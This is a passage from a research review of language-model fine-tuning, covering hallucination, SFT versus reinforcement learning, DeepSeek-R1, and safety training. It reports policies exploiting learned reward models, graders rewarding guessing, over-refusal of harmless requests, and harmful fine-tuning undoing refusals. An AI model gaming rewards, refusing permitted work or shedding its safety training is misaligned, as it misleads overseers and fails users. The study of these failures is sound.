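Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provide further support for learned guessing. They found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its false answers tend to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related research in which learning a new fact made its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts.

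Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and their training data contained only short-answer questions. Facts that are new to a model are harder to identify in long answers, so the size of the effect in an ordinary set of demonstrations is uncertain.

### Causes of fabrication outside the demonstrations

A model can make up facts without ever seeing a demonstration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining causes such errors even if every statement in the training text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and use the model's probabilities to classify them. With $V$ for the set of valid statements and $E$ for the set of plausible errors, they proved that

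$$\text{error rate when writing} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate when classifying} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things are true, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If nothing in the training text indicates someone's birthday, classification has an error rate near 50 per cent, no better than chance, and the model will be wrong almost every time it writes a date.

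The share of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many others are missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A developer can avoid such errors by further training the model to say "I don't know", though this makes it less well calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for the errors that remain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. A model that is 30 per cent sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is $p$, a guess then scores on average

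$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a level of 50 per cent, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of −0.4.

The way models are graded might lead developers to favour ones that guess, but Kalai and colleagues did not test how much of the problem this causes. They also separate false claims about the world from answers that contradict the user's prompt. InstructGPT's supervised model rarely added facts that weren't in the prompt, so it did well on a different problem from the one Schulman described.

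### Reinforcement learning and false statements

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce Schulman's result. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason has made them more likely to state falsehoods. One would expect this if the reward gives a point for a correct final answer and nothing for admitting doubt.

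A reward aimed at factual errors can do better. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) checks a model's answer against retrieved documents and gives an all-or-nothing reward for factual correctness. The trained model gave 44.4 per cent fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 21.7 per cent fewer on GPQA. It did this by saying "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge, and it did not get worse at mathematics, code or following instructions. A graded reward also improved factual accuracy but lowered answer quality.

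Some large improvements come mostly from checking answers as the model writes them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim was false, then used them to reward the model for correcting or withdrawing claims. The complete system, which also monitored the model and chose the best of 32 corrections, reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.

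SFT with "I don't know" answers and reinforcement learning with a factual reward thus work in much the same way, by getting the model to answer less often when it is likely to be wrong. SFT requires someone to identify in advance the questions the model is likely to get wrong, whereas reinforcement learning can find them from the model's own attempts, but only if the grader can detect false answers.

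### Choosing demonstrations and using the model's samples

For tone and format, a developer can probably get most of the benefit from a few hundred to a few thousand consistent answers to varied prompts. Teaching a skill such as mathematics takes many more examples of that skill. Facts in the examples need to be checked against what the base model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta applied this idea to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

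Some questions about unknown facts are worth keeping, because they are useful for training the model to answer "I don't know." The developer has to repeat the sorting for each new base model, since a stronger one may be able to answer questions that an earlier one could not. Stopping after a few epochs reduces the risk from any unknown facts that remain. This is a reason for caution about training for 16 epochs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, although the best stopping point may have been different for InstructGPT's broader data and different model.

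Training a model on its own samples avoids facts to which it gives no probability, but a strict filter can still select lucky guesses. If a model gets a question right on one attempt in 20, there is a 96 per cent chance that 64 attempts will include a right answer. A filter that keeps correct answers will then train the model to state confidently something it barely knows. Gekhman and colleagues call this a weakly known fact. Long training on such facts also reduced accuracy, though less than training on unknown facts did.

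The developer can avoid this by looking at all the attempts instead of only the best one. If most are right, a correct sample is a good training answer. If few are right, "I don't know" may be better, even though a labeller or reward model would probably score the lucky guess higher.

Samples from other models don't have this advantage. If the samples for OpenAI's smaller FeedME models came from larger models, those rated 7 could have contained many facts that the small models didn't know. Labellers' ratings would not have revealed this, since the answers could be entirely correct.

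A stronger model can also give feedback on answers that the learner writes, a method called on-policy distillation. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, argue on theoretical grounds that this is the optimal way to learn from an expert whose feedback is noisy. On-policy distillation trains the learner on its own mistakes, but the expert's corrections can still include facts that the learner doesn't know.

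## 2025 and 2026: supervised fine-tuning as the start for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely on problems whose answers a program can check by comparing a mathematical result with a reference answer or running code on test cases. In earlier work, the company had seen policies exploit learned reward models during long training runs, so it didn't use them for these problems. Without them, reinforcement learning could continue for thousands of updates, and it was no longer obvious that a model needed SFT first.

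### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first skipped SFT because they expected human examples of reasoning to limit the strategies a model could discover. They trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone and called the result R1-Zero. They used a fixed prompt to tell the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the output had the required format.

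The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question. The policy writes 16 answers, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

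The starting model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally. DeepSeek's base model began with 15.6 per cent accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. At that success rate, 16 attempts include at least one right answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with only 15 per cent of the time at a success rate of 1 per cent.

R1-Zero reached 77.9 per cent on the AIME after 10,400 updates. Its answers became much longer, and words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

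The longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that the base model's pretraining text contained a lot of reasoning, including many pages of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a strong base model with this kind of pretraining doesn't need a separate SFT stage, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without examples.

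R1-Zero also had faults that its reward did not penalise. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it finished with a bare result instead of an explanation. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it met all the format requirements for only 46.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 86.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model but had ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning.

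### How DeepSeek-R1 combined the stages

To fix these faults, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on a small set of reasoning examples, which DeepSeek called the cold start.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 selected samples, starting again from the base model.
4. Reinforcement learning on both reasoning problems and general requests.

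To create data for the cold start, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Simple rules removed repetitive text and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the reasoning in the language of the question and added a clear summary. Human annotators also rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model used that style in further examples, which people then checked. DeepSeek describes thousands of cold-start examples, while Lambert puts the number above 100,000.

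DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 before reinforcement learning mainly to make its reasoning pleasant to read. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 more often wrote "I". This first-person style was not entirely spontaneous, because DeepSeek had chosen examples written that way. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the style may make users trust the model more than they should.

For the larger SFT set, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem from the model produced by stage 2 and kept only the correct ones. If a rule could not grade an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 samples. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many came from the SFT data for DeepSeek-V3.

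The final set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, thousands of times as many as in InstructGPT's demonstrations. Creating DeepSeek's SFT data took only 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours that the company counts for R1-Zero and R1 together.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | 1. Cold start | 2. Reasoning RL | 3. Second SFT | 4. Final R1 |
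|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The DeepSeek-R1 paper correctly describes the cold-start model as partly worse at reasoning than R1-Zero, but that model started from the base model, not R1-Zero, so SFT on the small set raised the AIME score from about 16 to 59. Most of the ability R1-Zero had gained in thousands of updates could therefore pass to a new model through filtered samples.

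R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on the science questions, and it scored 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics competition, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1. Making R1's output more readable may have lowered its scores. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced coding performance.

The largest jump in preferred answers came in the final stage, when DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests. It used these models only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because the policy learned to exploit them when trained for longer. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human labellers, supplied the training comparisons for helpfulness, and another language model judged the answers in AlpacaEval, so some of the jump may reflect preferences that language models share.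 However, users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, also ranked R1 joint first in January 2025 after an adjustment for style.

The supervised model had a smaller role in R1 than in InstructGPT, where it was the reference for the KL penalty throughout reinforcement learning. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the penalty limited how quickly the policy changed but didn't keep it close to the supervised model.

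### The order of stages after R1

Lambert considers R1 the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow it. Later developers could skip the R1-Zero step by fine-tuning on filtered answers from existing reasoning models. Olmo 3, the openly documented model that Karouzos and colleagues analysed in 2026, was trained with SFT on such answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The comparisons used in DPO can correct behaviour that is hard to check with a rule.

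Other researchers mix the two stages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* and find that studies of practical applications moved towards combined training between 2023 and 2025. One method gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and has it write the rest, applying the SFT loss to the given part and reinforcement learning to the continuation. Another switches to SFT when the model does badly on a problem and back to reinforcement learning when it does well. Both address GRPO's weakness on problems where every attempt fails.

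### Choosing a supervised model to train further

In some companies, one team handles SFT and hands over the model with the best test scores to another team for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model also performs best after reinforcement learning.

They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on worked mathematical solutions, then trained each version with GRPO. In one group of experiments, they varied the number of examples and epochs. In another, they fine-tuned for one epoch on different selections of examples, such as the shortest or longest solutions. They measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The project covered hundreds of models and took more than a million GPU hours.

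Repeating the examples many times raised the score after SFT but often reduced the later gain from reinforcement learning. Eight epochs gave a better supervised model than two on the same data, but a visibly worse model after reinforcement learning. For Mistral, the SFT score rose for up to four epochs, while the final score stopped improving after two. For Qwen, more SFT lowered the final score, even though every supervised version was much better than the base model.

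With the same amount of computation, two epochs on half of a set usually did better than one epoch on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning. Moderate repetition seems to help, but going well beyond it does harm. The advantage that Kopiczko and colleagues found for many more epochs may therefore not last through reinforcement learning, which their tests did not include.

The score before reinforcement learning could be just as misleading for choosing examples. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises fast. But after reinforcement learning, models trained on the shortest solutions did worse than models trained on a random selection. The best final Qwen model had trained on 10,000 of the longest solutions and 10,000 of the shortest.

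Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out solutions, where a higher loss predicts less improvement. The other is pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ sampled answers right, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability of drawing $k$ wrong answers. Averaging over problems gives the model's score.

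Two models can each answer 25 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt but differ in how much GRPO can improve them. Suppose model A always solves the same quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 25 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Pass@64 is 25 per cent for A and almost 100 per cent for B. GRPO can't improve A, because A's 16 answers to any problem are all right or all wrong, but B has correct answers to learn from on nearly every problem.

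The table shows how well each measure ranked the supervised models by their final performance. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

| What the researchers varied | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of examples | Llama | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
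| Selection of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

The ordinary score was a fair guide, so the usual practice has some basis but is unreliable. Held-out loss can't be used to compare selections because a model trained on short solutions will predict long ones less well, whatever its potential. Each row covers only 10 to 17 supervised models. The researchers left Qwen out of these calculations because its final scores varied so little. The Llama and Mistral models had already been instruction-trained, so the experiments are weaker evidence about a first round of SFT on a base model.

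These results support OpenAI's decision to start PPO from a two-epoch model with a low held-out loss instead of the 16-epoch baseline. Held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop fine-tuning if people will use the supervised model directly, but a better guide if reinforcement learning follows.

### Memorising a rule or learning the task

A supervised model may also do well only on problems like those in its training data. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with a card game and a visual navigation task. In the card game, the model combines four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

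In training, a jack counts as 10, so a model given a 4, a 5, a 7 and a jack can make 24 as (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Under the new rule, a jack counts as 11, so that calculation gives 26 and the model has to find another, such as (11 − 7) × 5 + 4. Models trained further with SFT did badly after such changes, while reinforcement learning improved performance under new rules and in new visual settings. Reinforcement learning still began from a supervised model, because without SFT the output format was too unstable.

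Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced the result but found that it depended on when SFT stopped. They saved many versions (checkpoints) of a Llama model during SFT on the card game and started reinforcement learning from different ones. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rule rose until about checkpoint 140 and then fell, even though its loss and accuracy on the original rule kept improving.

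Reinforcement learning from a later checkpoint recovered much of the lost ability but rarely exceeded the early peak. It worked only from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the original problems. Outside this range, its attempts were too uniformly bad or good to provide a useful signal. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning restores ability the model loses during SFT. This is a fairer description than saying that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. However, a developer can identify the early peak only by testing on the changed rule, and developers can't always anticipate such changes.

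They also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on Open-R1, a public set of reasoning solutions, and followed this with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model had these scores on tests outside mathematics:

| Test | Best early SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
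| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

SFT on mathematics thus damaged largely unrelated abilities. Reinforcement learning reversed most of the drop in the average score, but almost none of the drop in instruction following. It also raised the knowledge score above its early peak. The 3-billion-parameter model recovered only about a third of the drop in its average score.

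Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tie forgetting to the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. A simple calculation suggests why reinforcement learning might move a model less than SFT does. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, it could learn to solve it every time by giving only its right answers, in their existing proportions, at a divergence of log 4, or 1.39. If SFT instead trained it to reproduce perfectly one outside solution to which it had given a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8, and long solutions are usually far less likely than that. In practice, reinforcement learning moves the model further than this minimum of log 4 because it also favours some right answers over others.

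### Changing the SFT loss

If the trouble comes from forcing the model towards unlikely text, a developer could reduce that pressure without any reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the gradient of the SFT loss, which gives the direction and size of each update. For an answer with probability $p$,

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$$

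They interpret this as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. The reward is multiplied by a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the demonstration. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the model would write the demonstration about once in 100 samples, and the weight of 100 makes up for its rarity. The weight is also why the standard loss changes the model most on text to which it gives a low probability.

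Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token and treats this multiplier as a constant. This cancels the $1/p$, so the update is the same as for the loss $-p$, one of the alternatives that Li, Qiu and colleagues compared with the logarithm.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 21.3 per cent on five mathematics tests before fine-tuning. After training on 100,000 mathematical solutions, it averaged 23.6 per cent with ordinary SFT and 37.2 per cent with DFT. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 1.0 per cent to 6.3 per cent with SFT and 11.0 per cent with DFT.

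DFT increases a token's weight as the token becomes more likely, so training increasingly favours tokens that were already likely. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, avoid this by calculating the token weights from a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model. PriFT-prob weights each token by the probability the frozen model gives it. PriFT-mass trains on a token only if that token and all those no more likely than it have a combined probability of at least 0.5 under the frozen model. If the frozen model gave three possible tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, PriFT-mass would train on the first or second but skip the third. Calculating the weights adds about 17 per cent to the compute for two epochs.

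They tested the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests:

| Training method | Accuracy before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Accuracy after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 66.4% | not reported | not reported |
| SFT | 23.2% | 55.0% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 57.4% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
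| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 63.8% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 65.6% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

DFT was 13 points ahead of SFT before reinforcement learning and 3 points behind afterwards, so again the better supervised model led to a worse final one. DFT was also slightly ahead on pass@16, so that measure did not predict the reversal. On a smaller Qwen model, DFT kept its lead over SFT. PriFT gave the highest accuracy after reinforcement learning on both models, but without a run that started from the model before fine-tuning, the experiment can't show that using any of these SFT methods first was better than reinforcement learning alone.

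Results with code suggest that much of PriFT-prob's advantage over ordinary SFT comes from not making the model worse. Ordinary SFT on a set of Python exercises lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 51.8 to 43.9 per cent, DFT lowered it to 42.2, and PriFT-prob raised it to 55.3. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and its own code may have been better than the examples.

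The KL explanation only partly fits these methods. In a test on medical questions, DFT moved the model much further from its starting point than SFT did, while PriFT stayed about as close as SFT. So distance alone doesn't explain why PriFT does better than SFT, or why DFT does so well in mathematics before reinforcement learning.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the generalization gap between SFT and RL in models that handle both images and text.

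### From mathematics to human preferences

Variety in the starting model probably matters for RLHF too, because PPO and GRPO both learn from the policy's own answers. But it may matter less than on checkable tasks, because a reward model gives different scores to two bad answers, so a policy can still improve on a prompt where no answer is good. A rule that returns only right or wrong gives no signal when every answer is wrong. Pass@64 also has no exact equivalent for preferences, since someone would have to decide what counts as a success. Held-out loss is easier to apply to RLHF, but Kang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics with GRPO.

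DeepSeek could also train for longer with checkable rewards, running more than 10,000 updates, compared with only 400 using learned preference rewards before exploitation became a concern. A policy that can safely change only a little will keep more of the supervised model's style and behavior, so the quality of the SFT answers may matter more for human preferences than the mathematics experiments suggest.

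Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF generalises better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs, an advantage similar to the one found for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. There is less reason to think that RLHF also restores abilities lost during SFT. In InstructGPT, plain PPO added to the alignment tax, and rewarding a model for pleasing labellers does nothing to protect its other abilities.

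The modified losses are the least likely to carry over unchanged to training an assistant. They give less weight to text that the model rates as improbable, which is reasonable when a strong mathematical model trains on someone else's solutions. But teaching an assistant new behaviour often depends on improbable tokens, such as the "cannot" in a refusal. If a base model would rarely write "cannot" at that point, DFT hardly trains it to do so, and PriFT-mass may exclude the token from training.

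## 2021 to 2026: safety behaviour learned from examples

InstructGPT's demonstrations taught the model little about when to refuse, because OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness first and few of the SFT prompts were sensitive. Two 2021 projects had already used examples to change how a model handled sensitive subjects. In both, a few examples also affected the model's behaviour on subjects the examples did not cover.

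### Eighty answers and fourteen conversations

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, chose eight sensitive subject areas and wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each. On human characteristics, for example, they wanted it to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They put together 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions were on broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered areas where the model had done badly at first, with questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?"

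They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the chosen positions, without knowing which model had written it. The models trained on the 80 answers got significantly better ratings than the others, and the ratings improved with model size. At the largest size, their text was also the least toxic according to Perspective API, followed by the control model's. On most capability tests, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of the base model's.

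The control passages were ordinary prose, while the 80 examples and all the test prompts used a question-and-answer format. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to answer questions calmly and at length, regardless of the values the examples expressed. Fine-tuning also introduced new associations. When the researchers had models describe religious groups, the base models' most common words for Jewish people included an insult and "Holocaust". The fine-tuned models produced "Intelligence" instead, which is also a stereotype.

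In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began with a prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations. Two of the researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the conversations, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations included a dangerous request for the assistant to refuse. Even so, the prompt made models better at choosing the less harmful of two answers, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers attributed the improvement to the "personality" that the conversations gave the assistant.

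A prompt of 4,600 words takes up space and computation every time someone uses the model. Fine-tuning on the conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect. Suppose a text counts from 1 to 63. A model that receives it as a prompt expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on it does not expect a new text to begin with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it. They called this *context distillation*, and its loss is

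$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $X$ is text from a large general collection. The divergence has the same direction as in SFT, but the target is the prompted model's full set of probabilities instead of a single token. If the prompted model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "Certainly" 0.3, the new model learns both numbers.

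The distilled model did about as well as the prompted model on many tests, including toxicity. Contractors preferred the prompted model about 53 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

Askell and colleagues also compared imitation with learning from judgements. For questions with two possible answers, such as whether an action is morally acceptable, training on both good and bad examples was little better than imitating good ones. For tasks with many degrees of quality, such as summarising, training on ranked examples did much better. They explain that imitation must use either the few best answers or a larger number of worse ones. A rating threshold involves the same tradeoff. This suggests that demonstrations may be enough to teach a model which requests to refuse, while comparisons do more to teach it how to refuse well. However, the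 experiments tested how well models could tell better answers from worse ones, which may differ from how well they write answers.

### Models that revise their own answers

Anthropic next found a way to create safety examples without paying people to write them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. The supervised stage of their method has four steps:

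1. The helpful model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The researchers instruct the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle. They used roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.
3. They instruct it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles chosen at random.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts and the final answers, without the criticism.

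In one example, the prompt was a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then criticised its own answer because getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Its revised answer advised against doing so for those reasons.

Filtering alone would have produced such answers slowly. If a helpful-only model declines one request in 200, a developer who keeps only the refusals discards 99.5 per cent of the samples. Rewriting can turn most of those samples into usable examples. Revisions written after a criticism were less harmful than revisions the model wrote directly, and repeated revision reduced harmfulness further.

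In the second stage, the supervised model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the better one according to a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning because doing so reduces the need for exploration and shortens training at that stage. A model that almost always complies would seldom write a good refusal for reinforcement learning to reward. After fine-tuning alone, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained with RLHF on human judgements of harm, and it was less helpful than both.

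The method was also meant to make the assistant less evasive. Crowd workers had rewarded Anthropic's earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests, so it often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. The revised answers engaged with the request and explained the assistant's objections to it.

Crowd workers judged the final models less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models. But for this test, the researchers told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This instruction favoured the new method, so the result partly reflects a change in what Anthropic wanted.

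### How many safety examples a model needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safe answers to unsafe questions. A few hundred of these safety examples, or about 3 per cent of the data, made harmful answers much less common without making the models significantly less capable on standard tests.

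When trained on too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, as Ouyang and colleagues had feared. The researchers measured this over-refusal with XSTest, whose prompts include questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). A developer therefore can't keep adding refusals until every harmful answer disappears.

A likely cause is that the training data did not teach the models to distinguish the two kinds of request. Suppose 40 safety examples contain the word "kill", and only 2 ordinary examples do. A model that refuses whenever the word appears will match 95 per cent of the training examples that contain it. If the developer adds 40 harmless questions containing "kill", with full answers, that figure falls to 49 per cent, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to decide whether to refuse. The choice of harmless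 examples may therefore matter as much as the number of refusals.

### Why learned refusals wear off

Further fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*, tested the chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on a very small number of harmful examples undid much of the models' safety training. Ordinary data also weakened it, though less. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of harmful test requests, up from under 1 per cent. Mixing safety examples into the new data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

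Both models had already gone through preference training, so that training had not made their refusals permanent. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with their base models on answers to harmful requests, and found that the two differed most in the first few tokens. Even a base model would usually continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only how an answer starts.

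The SFT loss encourages this. Suppose a demonstration refuses a request in 30 tokens. The base model gives the two opening tokens, "I cannot", a combined probability of one in 1,000, and each of the other 28 a probability of 0.8. The opening tokens contribute 6.9 to the loss and the other 28 contribute 6.2. Training therefore concentrates on the opening, and the model learns little about how to refuse once its answer has started another way.

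This may also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety behaviour. Helpful answers rarely start with a refusal, so training on thousands of them can make a model less likely to start with one, whatever the prompt.

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which made refusals more robust in their tests. The first adds training examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, much as Ross and colleagues wanted experts to show a learner how to recover from its own mistakes. The second limits how much later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first few tokens. This limit only works if the developer controls the later fine-tuning, as a company does when customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because anyone with a copy of an open model can leave it out.

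By 2026, AI agents could develop remedies for known faults like these. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents' best methods reduced the problems on a benchmark they had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could measure their progress on existing benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about faults for which nobody has a test.

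### Filtering answers that reason about a written policy

OpenAI returned to training on highly rated samples in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), a method it used for its o-series reasoning models. FeedME relied on labellers to write demonstrations and rate samples. In deliberative alignment, language models do both jobs with the help of a written safety policy:

1. A reasoning model trained without safety data receives a request together with the relevant parts of the policy. It reasons about how the policy applies, then answers.
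2. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI keeps only the samples with high scores.
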